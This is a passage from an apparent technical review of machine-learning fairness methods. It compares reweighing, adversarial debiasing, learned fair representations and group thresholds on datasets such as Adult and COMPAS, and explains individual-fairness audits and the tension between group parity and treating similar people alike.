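Adversarial debiasing changed the order less within each group than overall. This is desirable because a method that narrows a gap between groups has to move people in one group relative to the other. A τ of 0.729 still means that about one pair in seven switched places.

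LFR showed the reverse pattern on Adult. It ranked people almost at random within each sex, and the little order that remained came from the difference between men and women. Its AUC, which measures how well its scores rank people, was 0.623, while a score based on sex alone would have an AUC of about 0.62 on this dataset.

Learned fair representations (LFR) are meant to hide group membership, but here the LFR scores seem to have contained little information besides group membership. Where the gaps were near zero, this was only because hardly anyone's score passed the cut-off. On COMPAS, where many people passed, LFR widened the statistical parity difference (SPD) from −0.376 to −0.866.

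These failures reflect the settings as well as the method. Using the same toolkit with tuned settings, Krco and colleagues got 81.7% accuracy from LFR on Adult while selecting more than 17% of each sex. Default settings also hurt adversarial debiasing on a small dataset of 649 Portuguese students, where SPD worsened from −0.104 to −0.573.

### When reordering within a group is justified

Goethals and colleagues prove a theorem about when a method has a good reason to reorder people in the same group. Suppose person x in group a has a fair probability p(x, a) of deserving the favourable decision, but a model trained on biased data gives the score S(x, a) instead. Group-specific thresholds on S can reproduce every optimal decision based on p if and only if, for almost all pairs x and x′ in the same group,

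p(x, a) ≤ p(x′, a) implies S(x, a) ≤ S(x′, a)

A separate threshold for each group is enough if the bias hasn't changed the order within the groups. In the paper's example, women's scores are 10% too low at every level of education. A threshold of 0.45 for women and 0.50 for men corrects this bias completely, and reordering women would only add errors. But if employers had marked down mothers but not other women, the order among women would be wrong. No single threshold for women could correct that, so a method that reordered them might be justified.

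Nobody can observe the fair probabilities, so a developer has to justify one of these assumptions using knowledge of how the data arose. LFR and adversarial debiasing reorder people without stating one. Reweighing a logistic regression that uses group membership as an input avoids this problem, at least in the ideal case described earlier, because it shifts everyone in a group by the same amount.

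The theorem assumes that bias is the only error in the scores. Real scores contain other errors, and reordering can correct some of them. On Adult, adversarial debiasing raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. On the student data, it lowered the AUC in both groups. The AUC within each group is therefore a sensible test of whether reordering helped, if the labels are trustworthy.

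### Different people in each run

Different people may gain and lose each time, even if the numbers stay the same. In the loan example, a lender that wanted to halve its SPD with the least loss of accuracy would reject 200 of the privileged group's 400 middle scorers. The lender cannot tell these applicants apart, and any choice of 200 gives the same SPD and expected accuracy. Two lenders who chose at random would agree on only about half of the 400.

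Krco and colleagues measured this by training each method ten times. The table shows the percentage of people whose decision differed from the ordinary model's, first in an average run and then in all ten runs.

| Dataset | Adversarial debiasing | LFR | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.6 / 4.2 | 11.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
| COMPAS | 16.5 / 1.5 | 24.5 / 3.3 | 16.0 / 13.5 |
| Dutch census | 20.7 / 13.0 | 25.8 / 4.6 | 18.2 / 17.3 |

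On COMPAS, fewer than one in ten of the decisions that adversarial debiasing changed in an average run were changed in every run. Adjusting thresholds changed decisions for mostly the same people each time. Some of the instability of the other two methods probably comes from retraining a neural network, which would change some decisions even without a fairness method. The table doesn't include a retrained ordinary network for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the instability comes from retraining.

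Krco and colleagues also compared the methods with each other. On all five datasets, fewer than 9% of the people whose decisions were changed by at least one method had them changed by every method. This is a strict measure, since a single erratic method can bring it close to zero. The models were also not always equally accurate. On Adult, accuracy ranged from 77.0% to 83.2%.

Some people gained little from any method. Among people under about 26 in the Adult dataset, one sex's selection rate was less than half the other's with nearly every method, although the overall rates for the two sexes were almost equal. Few people of that age have high incomes, so these ratios are based on small numbers.

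In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, applied fairness methods to each, and measured how much each person's score varied across the models before and after. When predicting student performance, the ordinary models mostly agreed. With a fairness method called reductions, predictions were consistent for roughly half of the students but comparable to a coin flip for 20%.

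Long and colleagues tested fairness methods on data from 50,000 Brazilian students. The methods cut the average absolute difference between groups in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, scores varied less across models for the more stable half of the students and much more for the other half. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students, so the gap can be small without this instability. The study did not test reweighing, adversarial debiasing or LFR, and reweighing adds no randomness of its own.

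Adding a fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues give a case in which the most accurate threshold has too large a gap. Two other thresholds, one on each side of it, meet the fairness limit and are as accurate as each other. The requirement has replaced one best model with two, and these give different decisions to people who score between the two thresholds.

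### Reducing arbitrary decisions

Long and colleagues address this by averaging the scores of several models. If two separate ensembles each average m models with equal weights, the probability that their scores for a given person differ by at least ν is at most 4e^(−ν²m/2). For 30 models and a difference of 0.5, this bound is 9%. In their experiments, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on a US school dataset reduced the variation to that of single ordinary models, and the gaps stayed small. The method requires training many models, and there is no proof that the average of several fair models is always fair.

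Later work suggests that the problem varies by task. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models with similar gaps in error rates can give individuals the same prediction far more often than in the theoretical worst case. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, treat the variety of equally accurate models partly as an opportunity. They developed ways to sample such models and find those with the smallest gaps, and they recommend doing this instead of accepting whichever model training happens to produce.

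Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the similarly accurate models assigns, so that nobody gets a worse score because of an arbitrary choice of model. The rule suits decisions without a fixed quota, but a lender that gave every applicant the most favourable of several scores would approve more loans and have more defaults.

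## Testing whether similar individuals are treated alike

Krco and colleagues compared several models' decisions about the same person, whereas individual fairness concerns one model's decisions about similar people. To test for it, an auditor needs a rule for who counts as similar and a way to decide from thousands of comparisons whether the model passes.

### The formal definition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a classifier M to satisfy the following condition for every pair of people x and y:

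D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the similarity metric, which is 0 for people who are alike in everything that matters for the decision and grows as they become less alike. Mx stands for person x's chances of each outcome, and D measures how much two people's chances differ. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If one applicant has a 70% chance of a loan, another at a distance of 0.1 must have a chance between 60% and 80%, and one at a distance of 0 must also have a 70% chance.

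Later versions of the definition allow decisions about two people x and y to differ by at most L × d(x, y), where d(x, y) is the distance between them and L is a constant that someone has to choose in advance. If L is large enough, any classifier meets this condition for a finite number of people at positive distances from each other. Only people at distance zero must get equal treatment whatever the value of L.

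Ordinary cut-offs fit this definition badly. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 always approves an applicant who scores 0.501 and always rejects one who scores 0.499, so their probabilities of approval are 1 and 0 although they are almost alike. The lender could avoid this jump by approving applicants at random, with a probability that rises gradually around the cut-off. Giving everyone the same probability would also avoid it, but such a classifier is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that meet the condition. They want the similarity metric to be public, and expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose it rather than the company that makes the decisions.

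The condition covers every possible pair of people, but an auditor sees only some of these pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method based on sampling can guarantee that the condition holds, even with a small allowance for error. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes auditing as a search for a "witness", a pair that violates the condition as strongly as possible. Alternatively, an auditor can estimate how much unequal treatment there is across the whole population.

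### An audit that exchanges similar people

Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, take the population approach. If a model treats similar people alike, then exchanging people for similar people should hardly affect its performance. The auditor only needs to query the model, without seeing how it works inside. The audit has five steps:

1. Choose a similarity metric. People with different true labels always count as infinitely far apart, so the auditor cannot exchange a repayer for a defaulter.
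2. Choose a loss. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, so its average is the error rate.
3. Find the exchanges that raise the average loss most, while keeping the average squared distance within a small budget ε.
4. Record the increase in loss. This is the Fair Transport Hypothesis (FaiTH) statistic.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for the statistic and compare it with the largest increase the auditor will tolerate.

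The third step is a transport problem, like planning the cheapest way to ship goods between warehouses. Suppose there are finitely many types of people. Let f_i be the share of type i in the audit data, l_i the model's loss on that type, c_ij the squared distance between types i and j, and Π_ij the share of all people whom the auditor moves from i to j. The auditor then maximises

Σ_ij Π_ij (l_j − l_i), subject to Σ_j Π_ij = f_i and Σ_ij c_ij Π_ij ≤ ε

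This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For example, suppose a model judges type A correctly and type B wrongly, and the distance between them is 0.1. Moving someone from A to B has a squared distance of 0.1² = 0.01, so if the average over the population can be at most 0.002, the auditor can move up to 20% of the population. If type A makes up half the population, the FaiTH statistic is 0.20. If type A makes up only 15%, the auditor can move everyone in it, and the statistic is 0.15.

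### Why the ordinary bootstrap can fail

An audit covers only a sample of people, so the statistic has sampling error. Statisticians often estimate this error with the bootstrap. They draw n people with replacement from the n people in the sample, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. The method works if the statistic responds smoothly to small changes in the data, but the solution of an optimization problem may not.

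In the example above, the FaiTH statistic equals type A's share of the population or 0.20, whichever is smaller. Suppose type A's true share is exactly 20%. Half of all samples would then contain a larger share, and each would give a statistic of exactly 0.20. But if type A's share of the auditor's own sample is one standard error below 20%, only 16% of the bootstrap samples will have a share above 20%. A larger audit would not fix this mismatch, because the standard error would shrink but the sample share would typically still be about one standard error from 20%.

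Xue and colleagues therefore draw fewer people each time, a method called the m-out-of-n bootstrap. Their rule of thumb is m = 2√n, or 80 people from a sample of 1,600. Samples of 80 vary so much that the original sample's deviation matters less. In this example, 41% of them would exceed 20%, much closer to the correct 50%. The auditor then rescales the results to the full sample size. The method becomes exact as m grows, provided m becomes an ever smaller fraction of n.

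For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor calculates

lower bound = FaiTH − c/√n

where c is the 95th percentile of √m × (bootstrap FaiTH − original FaiTH). If the lower bound exceeds the tolerance δ, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair. In large samples, this wrongly condemns a model within the tolerance at most 5% of the time.

### The COMPAS test

For COMPAS, Xue and colleagues set the distance between people who differ only in race or sex to zero, and all other distances to infinity. The auditor can then change a person's race or sex without using any of the budget, but can change nothing else, so the size of the budget doesn't matter. With the 0-1 loss, the auditor can raise the error rate only by making correct predictions wrong. The FaiTH statistic is therefore the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race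 or sex were different.

The loan example shows how the FaiTH statistic differs from a group gap. The ordinary lender uses only the credit score, so its statistic is zero even though its SPD is −0.40. The reweighed model that uses group membership has an SPD of zero, but it rejects the privileged group's 400 middle scorers and approves the unprivileged group's 400. Among these 800 applicants, it correctly rejects 200 defaulters and correctly approves 200 repayers. All 400 of those correct decisions would be wrong if the applicants belonged to the other group, so the statistic is 400 out of 2,000 applicants, or 0.20.

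The statistic leaves out the other 400 middle scorers because the model already misclassifies them. They include 200 people in the privileged group who would have repaid and were denied a loan, but would have got one in the other group. These applicants have perhaps the strongest complaint, so an auditor should also report how many decisions change in total.

With these distances, the FaiTH statistic is a proportion, so the usual formula for its standard error works. For a value of 0.06 among 1,600 people, the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/1,600) = 0.006, and the one-sided lower bound is 0.05. Among 100 people, the lower bound would be only 0.02, so a model can pass because the audit was small.

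Xue and colleagues trained each model on 70% of the data and audited it on the rest. They used AIF360's versions of the three fairness methods and repeated the experiment 50 times. The table gives the averages.

| Model | FaiTH | Accuracy | AOD | EOD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.67 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
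| Reweighing | 0.15 | 0.66 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| LFR | 0.07 | 0.66 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Selected L1 logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.66 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 |

Reweighing and adversarial debiasing nearly closed the group gaps but more than doubled the share of people whose correct decision depended on race or sex. Race had a large coefficient in the reweighed regression. With adversarial debiasing, the worst-case swap of race or sex would raise the error rate from 0.35 to 0.53.

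Xue and colleagues found that LFR halved SPD, while its FaiTH statistic was only 0.01 higher than the ordinary model's, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between repeats. Their figures do not show that LFR made individual fairness worse, although they write that the group methods "tend to exacerbate individual fairness violations". The figures also do not show the gain in individual fairness that Zemel and colleagues expected from LFR.

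The result for adversarial debiasing is less certain than the one for reweighing. The table has no ordinary neural network as a baseline, so part of the increase could come from using a neural network rather than from the debiasing. The results for adversarial debiasing also varied greatly, with a standard deviation in SPD of 0.13, which is larger than the average gap of −0.08. The standard deviation for reweighing was 0.04.

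### Where the tolerance came from

Xue and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0365, the midpoint of estimates from Wikipedia of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. They reasoned that race and sex should not add more errors than the criminal justice system already makes. The comparison is loose, since a wrongful conviction is a different kind of error from a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend.

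The average lower bounds were 0.05 for the ordinary regression, 0.06 for LFR, 0.14 for reweighing and 0.16 for adversarial debiasing. Judging by these averages, the ordinary regression and LFR would pass instead of failing at any tolerance between 0.06 and 0.14, but reweighing and adversarial debiasing would still fail. Xue and colleagues also prove that small errors in the similarity metric change the statistic only slightly. The proof assumes finite distances and a loss that changes gradually with distance, so it does not cover the COMPAS test.

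Only the last model in the table passed. It is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Xue and colleagues tried many penalty strengths, discarded every model whose lower bound on validation data exceeded the tolerance, and kept the most accurate of the rest. In the run they describe in detail, the chosen model dropped sex but still used race. Its average lower bound on the audit data was 0.01. Because they selected this model by its FaiTH result, it had an advantage over the other methods, which were not tuned for the test. Most of the group gaps also remained.

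The solution to the transport problem also identifies the people affected. In one audit, the ordinary regression correctly predicted that 31 Black men and 19 white men over 45 would reoffend, but would have predicted the opposite if they had been women. It also correctly cleared some young white people and Black women whom it would have labelled as reoffenders if they had been Black men. The audit found no such cases among people aged 25 to 45. A developer could use this pattern to look for the problem without seeing the audit data.

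### Counting every changed decision

The flip rate is the share of people whose decision changes when the auditor switches their protected attribute, whether or not the original decision was correct. In the loan example, the reweighed lender has a flip rate of 800/2,000 = 0.40, twice its FaiTH statistic. *FairMask* (2021) reports flip rates for random forests with several fairness methods. The table shows medians over 20 runs, in percent.

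| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary forest | Reweighing | Reject option classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 20 | 2 | 24 |
| Adult, race | 9 | 4 | 28 |
| COMPAS, sex | 28 | 30 | 36 |
| COMPAS, race | 24 | 19 | 34 |
| German Credit, sex | 14 | 8 | 44 |
| Bank marketing, age | 31 | 3 | 69 |

Reweighing lowered the flip rate in every row but one. On COMPAS it made little difference, whereas it more than doubled the FaiTH statistic of Xue and colleagues' logistic regression. The two results do not contradict each other, because the learner, the measure and the data preparation differ, but they mean that reweighing does not always make individual treatment worse. On Adult, reweighing improved the flip rate but reduced accuracy in the test for sex from 83% to 75%.

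Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, ran a similar test with newer methods. One was exponentiated gradient, the method from Cruz and Hardt's study that trains a series of models on reweighted data. Compared with an ordinary decision tree, it cut the flip rate for sex from 17% to 3% on Adult and from 22% to 11% on COMPAS. For race on COMPAS, the rate fell from 21% to 15%, so about one decision in seven still depended on recorded race. Someone who looked only at the group gaps would miss this, because the model's absolute AOD was 0.02, its EOD 0.04 and its SPD 0.05.

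FairMask, the method the 2021 paper is named after, had a flip rate of zero in all these tests. It replaces the real protected attribute with one predicted from the person's other features, so switching the real one cannot change the model's output. Its SPD for race on COMPAS was still 0.10 in Peng and colleagues' experiment. A model that never receives the attribute would also have a flip rate of zero, and would get a perfect score on the COMPAS version of the FaiTH audit. Neither test detects unequal treatment through other features that reveal a person's group.

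### Testing models that don't receive race or sex

*Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that can detect such indirect effects. The test also works with continuous features such as working hours, whereas the theory behind FaiTH requires a finite number of types.

The auditor starts from a real person and changes the features in small steps, each in the direction that most increases

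loss − λ × (squared distance from the original person)

A larger λ keeps the altered person closer to the original. After a fixed number of steps, the auditor divides the loss on the altered person by the loss on the original. The test statistic is the lower 95% confidence bound for the average of these ratios. Maity and colleagues reject a model as unfair if this bound exceeds 1.25. They adapted this tolerance from the American four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Their version allows a person's loss to rise to at most five fourths of its original value.

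The search may stop before it finds the worst alteration, so the test can miss an unfair model, but stopping early does not cause false alarms. The auditor needs the model's gradients, so the test suits a company's own staff better than outsiders.

On the Adult dataset, the models did not receive race or sex. To build a metric, Maity and colleagues trained one logistic regression to predict sex from the other features and another to predict race. The metric ignores differences along the two coefficient vectors, so people who differ only in the combinations of features that predict sex or race are at distance zero.

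The test covered four neural networks or methods. "Projection" removes the same directions from the data before training. "Reductions" is exponentiated gradient with equalized odds as its goal. SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness) trains a network to perform well even on the kind of altered versions of people's data that the audit looks for. The table shows averages over ten repeats, with absolute values for AOD.

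| Dataset and method | Balanced accuracy | AOD, sex | AOD, race | Test statistic | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary network | 0.817 | 0.151 | 0.061 | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Adult, projection | 0.825 | 0.147 | 0.053 | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Adult, reductions | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Adult, SenSR | 0.765 | 0.074 | 0.048 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |
| COMPAS, ordinary network | 0.675 | 0.218 | 0.260 | 2.39 | 10 of 10 |
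| COMPAS, projection | 0.641 | 0.039 | 0.227 | 1.16 | 2 of 10 |
| COMPAS, reductions | 0.652 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 1.76 | 10 of 10 |
| COMPAS, SenSR | 0.640 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 1.10 | 0 of 10 |

The reductions method had the smallest group gaps on both datasets but failed the individual fairness audit every time. It made individual treatment worse on Adult and somewhat better on COMPAS. SenSR always passed the audit and narrowed every group gap, but the race gap on COMPAS barely changed and balanced accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5 percentage points. SenSR trains with a metric built by the same technique as the audit's, so passing under an independently chosen metric would be stronger evidence of individual fairness.

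Ratios of losses can exaggerate small changes. If the correct outcome's estimated probability falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.051, a ratio of five, though the decision stays the same. Maity and colleagues therefore also compared error rates before and after the alterations. On Adult, the error-rate version gave 2.26 for the ordinary network, 3.28 for reductions and 1.08 for SenSR. These results varied much less between repeats than the loss-based ones, so they are better evidence that reductions worsened individual fairness.

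The 1.25 tolerance would also change some of the pass/fail results in Xue and colleagues' COMPAS table. The ordinary regression would pass, since the worst exchange raises its error rate from 0.33 to 0.39, a ratio of 1.18. LFR would also pass, with a ratio of 1.21. Reweighing, at 1.44, and adversarial debiasing, at 1.51, would still fail.

### Prediction sensitivity

An auditor can use prediction sensitivity to check whether a particular decision depended on a protected attribute. It is the absolute value of the derivative, |∂F/∂a|, where F is the model's score and a is the attribute. Software for training neural networks can compute it quickly. *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (Ngong, Maughan and Near, 2020) adds a smoothed version, which takes the largest sensitivity among many slightly altered copies of a person. This guards against a value that is low for the person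 but high for someone nearly identical.

One study audited networks on Adult and COMPAS before and after adversarial training with a different method from Zhang and colleagues'. After training, most predictions had low sensitivity. But one convolutional network on Adult still had a cluster of highly sensitive predictions, which suggests that its decisions about some people depended strongly on a protected attribute.

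The evidence is preliminary because nobody knows which individual predictions are truly unfair. As a stand-in, Ngong and colleagues labelled a prediction "unfair" if the ordinary and debiased models disagreed about it. On the Adult dataset, the models disagreed on 1,015 of 6,188 test predictions for one type of network and 1,280 for the other. Some of these disagreements may only reflect the randomness of training.

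A derivative can also be misleading for an attribute with only two values. If switching the attribute lowers a person's log-odds from 4 to −4 in a logistic model, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.02, but the sensitivity at the starting point is only 0.14. For someone whose log-odds rise from 0 to 1, the score changes from 0.50 to 0.73, yet the sensitivity is 0.25. Sensitivity would wrongly rank the second person as more affected than the first. Querying the model again with the attribute switched is just as easy and gives the actual change. Like the flip rate, sensitivity also misses the influence of other features that reveal the group.

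### Searching for the worst cases

Recent audits search the whole range of possible inputs, including people who do not appear in any dataset. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines a solver with a random search. The solver looks for two people who differ only in protected attributes but whose scores are further apart than a set tolerance, and either finds such a pair or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the random search starts from that pair and looks for more extreme cases.

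To measure the severity of a violation, Akash and colleagues divide the range of scores into equal bands and count how many bands a person's score can fall into when only the protected attributes change. For one network trained on Adult, with 90 possible combinations of these attributes, the count reached 19. On average, only about four of the 2,245 cases they found were that extreme, so an audit that stopped at the first few violations would probably have missed them. Counting violations alone also treats a small difference in scores the same as a difference across most of the scale.

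These searches do not show how many real people are affected, since some of the combinations they find may hardly ever occur. The FaiTH statistic, on the other hand, can be close to zero even when a model treats one applicant in 10,000 very unfairly. An auditor needs both kinds of test to find out how widespread and how severe the problem is.

Developers can use the cases a search finds to limit the harm. Akash and colleagues retrained the Adult network on their cases, which reduced violations from 2,245 to about 770. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) instead derives rules that describe where a model discriminates. When a new person matches one of these rules, the system holds the decision for human review. This reduced the remaining cases from 2,250 to 2 in one program, and to zero in four of the six programs tested. The model itself does not change, so the outcome for these people depends on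 the reviewers.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to prevent violations during training. They start with a network that ignores the protected attribute, then randomly replace that attribute in some training records so that the expected updates preserve equal treatment. A separate verifier proved that networks for six datasets were fair, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. This guarantee covers every possible input, but it applies only to people who are identical except for the protected attribute, and a network that gave everyone the same decision would also satisfy it.

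Two rejected applicants can also differ in how much they would have to change to get a loan, which researchers call recourse. One might need slightly more savings, while the other might need twice the income. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) tested preprocessing methods on five credit datasets and found that smaller group gaps did not reliably make recourse more equal. Resampling that favoured unprivileged people near the decision boundary worked better. Flip rates and the FaiTH statistic miss this inequality between rejected applicants because they measure only changes in the decision.

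## Why a model can close group gaps and fail the individual test

In the loan example, reweighing closed the gap in selection rates without lowering accuracy. The same change in the model also made the decision depend on group membership for 40% of applicants.

### How reweighing adds a group coefficient

The lender's original estimates depend only on the credit score. Middle scorers repay half the time in both groups, so a logistic regression trained on enough data would give group membership a coefficient of zero. Reweighing lowers the log-odds by 0.49 for everyone in the privileged group and raises them by 0.49 for everyone in the unprivileged group, so the group coefficient becomes 0.98.

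Moving from a middle to a high credit score is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so belonging to the unprivileged group counts about 70% as much as a full step in credit score.

This coefficient splits only the middle scorers, who make up 40% of applicants, across the 0.5 cut-off. The model is correct for half of them, which is why the FaiTH statistic rises from 0 to 0.20.

The same kind of shift probably explains the large race coefficient in the COMPAS model that Xue and colleagues reweighed.

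Reweighing does not always have this effect, because it adds its shift to the model's existing group coefficient. If the ordinary model had lowered the unprivileged group's scores by 0.98, reweighing would have cancelled the penalty, and equal records would have received equal scores. On Adult, where 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, the shift is about 1.29 in women's favour. If the ordinary random forests in the FairMask experiments lowered women's scores by a similar amount, that would explain why reweighing cut the flip rate for sex from 20% to 2%.

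### What follows for adversarial debiasing and LFR

Adversarial debiasing can produce the same kind of rule if the predictor receives group membership as an input. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, the predicted log-odds for two people with the same value of the feature u differed by 0.6 if they belonged to different groups.

AIF360's version of adversarial debiasing aims at equalized odds instead of equal selection rates, but the problem remains. In the loan example, the lender equalised the odds by approving 11% of the privileged group's middle scorers and 89% of the unprivileged group's. Adversarial debiasing should therefore raise the FaiTH statistic too. The statistic was higher in the COMPAS audit, although Xue and colleagues had no ordinary neural network for comparison.

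A predictor that does not receive group membership gives the same score to identical records. The adversary can then only make the predictor rely less on features that reveal the group. In the loan example, the only feature that reveals the group is the credit score, and without it the lender's accuracy would drop to 0.50.

The full version of learned fair representations (LFR) uses separate feature weights for each group, so it can give different scores to people who differ only in their group. Other versions can do this only if group membership is itself a feature. Because the prediction depends on the version, the reasoning doesn't predict a clear rise or fall for LFR, and the COMPAS audit found neither.

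### When parity and similar treatment conflict

Suppose the lender must give people with the same credit score the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. Let q_H, q_M and q_L be the chances for high, middle and low scorers. Middle scorers make up 40% of each group, so q_M cancels out:

SPD = (0.1 − 0.5) × q_H + (0.5 − 0.1) × q_L = −0.4 × (q_H − q_L)

If the lender treats equal scores equally, the gap in selection rates between groups is zero only if high and low scorers have the same chance of selection. That makes the score useless and lowers accuracy to 0.50. The lender can have any two of equal selection rates, equal treatment of equal scores, and decisions that make full use of the score, but not all three. The table shows some compromises.

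| Lender's rule | SPD | Largest difference in approval chance at the same score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | −0.40 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Approve 25% of privileged and 75% of unprivileged middle scorers | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Equalized odds | −0.09 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Reweighed decisions | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Smaller difference at every score | 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Same chance for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

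In the fifth row, the lender approves 71% of high, 36% of middle and 0% of low scorers in the privileged group, and 100%, 64% and 29% in the unprivileged group. Half of each group gets a loan, and group membership changes an applicant's chance of approval by at most 29 percentage points. But the lender now rejects some good risks and approves some bad ones.

Dwork and colleagues prove that a classifier that treats similar people similarly can depart from parity by at most the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move for their features to match the other group's. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances of repayment. To match the unprivileged group, 40% of the privileged group would have to move from high to low scores, a distance of 0.6. The limit is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 =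 0.24. A lender that approved each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repayment would treat similar applicants similarly and reach this limit, with an SPD of −0.24.

If the groups are alike in the relevant features, the earthmover distance between them is zero, and treating similar people alike guarantees parity. The savings example from the discussion of LFR meets this condition if the metric ignores the district. A lender that approves high savers then treats similar people alike and has no group gap. Removing the influence of irrelevant features that reveal the group can therefore serve both goals, and the goals conflict only over the part of a gap that comes from relevant features.

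This theorem shows that similar treatment no longer guarantees parity when groups are very different. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) wrongly concludes from it that such groups cannot have both kinds of fairness at once, though giving everyone the same chance satisfies both. The same review describes an experiment in which Zhou applied a preprocessing method aimed at parity to the Adult dataset. Individual fairness declined more the further apart the groups' features were, and it was more likely to decline when the groups differed in their averages than when they differed in their spread.

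### How general the conflict is

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument that applies to scores as well as decisions. Suppose a model's scores differ between groups, and a developer adjusts them as little as possible to make them independent of group. The adjustment has to depend on the group, so at some original score, two people from different groups end up with different scores even though the distance between them was zero. This violates the condition "difference in outcome ≤ L × distance" for every constant L.

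Their review also says that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible "except in trivial cases", citing a proof in Xu and Strohmer's *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024). The proof applies only to adjustments that achieve parity with the smallest possible squared error, and it assumes that the adjustment covers every possible score in every group. Xu and Strohmer also show that parity can be compatible with a looser definition of individual fairness. This definition requires people closer than ε to have outcomes less than δ apart, so it can tolerate a small difference between the outcomes of identical people.

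For example, suppose a college predicts students' grades and the predictions for men are 0.2 points higher than for women at every rank. With equal numbers of men and women, the smallest adjustment that closes the gap lowers every man's prediction by 0.1 and raises every woman's by 0.1. A man and a woman whose original predictions were less than 0.05 apart can then differ by almost 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25. The adjustment is acceptable if the college tolerates differences of up to 0.25 between such students. If it tolerates only 0.15, it can move each prediction by only 0.05, which closes half of the gap.

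This helps more with scores than with yes-or-no decisions. Approval and rejection are a full unit apart, so any tolerance below 1 rules out giving identical applicants opposite decisions. Randomising decisions can reduce the difference, but as the loan table shows, doing so leaves part of the group gap or lowers accuracy.

### How the choice of metric can reverse the verdict

The individual audit can also miss unfairness. Any model that ignores race and sex passes under the COMPAS metric, however large its group gaps. A model that gives everyone the same decision also passes, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* cites this as Fleisher's reason for thinking that individual fairness alone is not enough.

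Dwork and colleagues describe how a company that wants to avoid minority customers could drive most of them away while treating people with similar credit scores alike. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority have low scores. If the company showed a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score, it would lose most of the minority and keep most of the majority.

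Treating equal records equally may also be unfair if the records reflect past discrimination. If earlier lenders refused loans to the unprivileged group, for example, its members had fewer chances to build a good credit history. One could then argue that the best candidates in that group resemble the best candidates in the privileged group, even if their scores are lower. Dwork and colleagues mention this as one philosophy behind affirmative action and suggest adjusting the distances between groups accordingly. Xu and Strohmer distinguish absolute similarity, based on a person's position in the whole population, from relative similarity, based on their position within their own group.

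The choice between them reverses the result in the loan example. The original lender approves the top 90% of the privileged group and the top 50% of the unprivileged group, so people ranked between those two cutoffs are approved only if they belong to the privileged group. The reweighed lender approves the top half of each group. The table shows the share of applicants who would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other group, with ties in rank broken at random.

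| | Same credit score counts as similar | Same rank within the group counts as similar |
|---|---|---|
| Original lender | 0% | 40% |
| Reweighed lender | 40% | 0% |

An audit cannot determine which column is right. If only the chance of repayment matters and the recorded repayments are accurate, the first column is right. The second column treats middle scorers in the unprivileged group, half of whom repay, like high scorers in the privileged group, 80% of whom repay. Justifying this requires either evidence that the records are biased or a moral argument that people should not lose loans because of unjust disadvantages, even if those disadvantages make repayment less likely.

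### Disputes over who should define similarity

Researchers have raised the problem of defining similarity between people since the early work on individual fairness. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that defining a similarity metric seems to require solving a fairness problem first. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people "an essentially contested construct", so any practical measure of it is likely to leave out something that matters. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the definition of individual fairness circular. Consistency may be necessary for fairness, but it does not determine which differences between people justify treating them differently.

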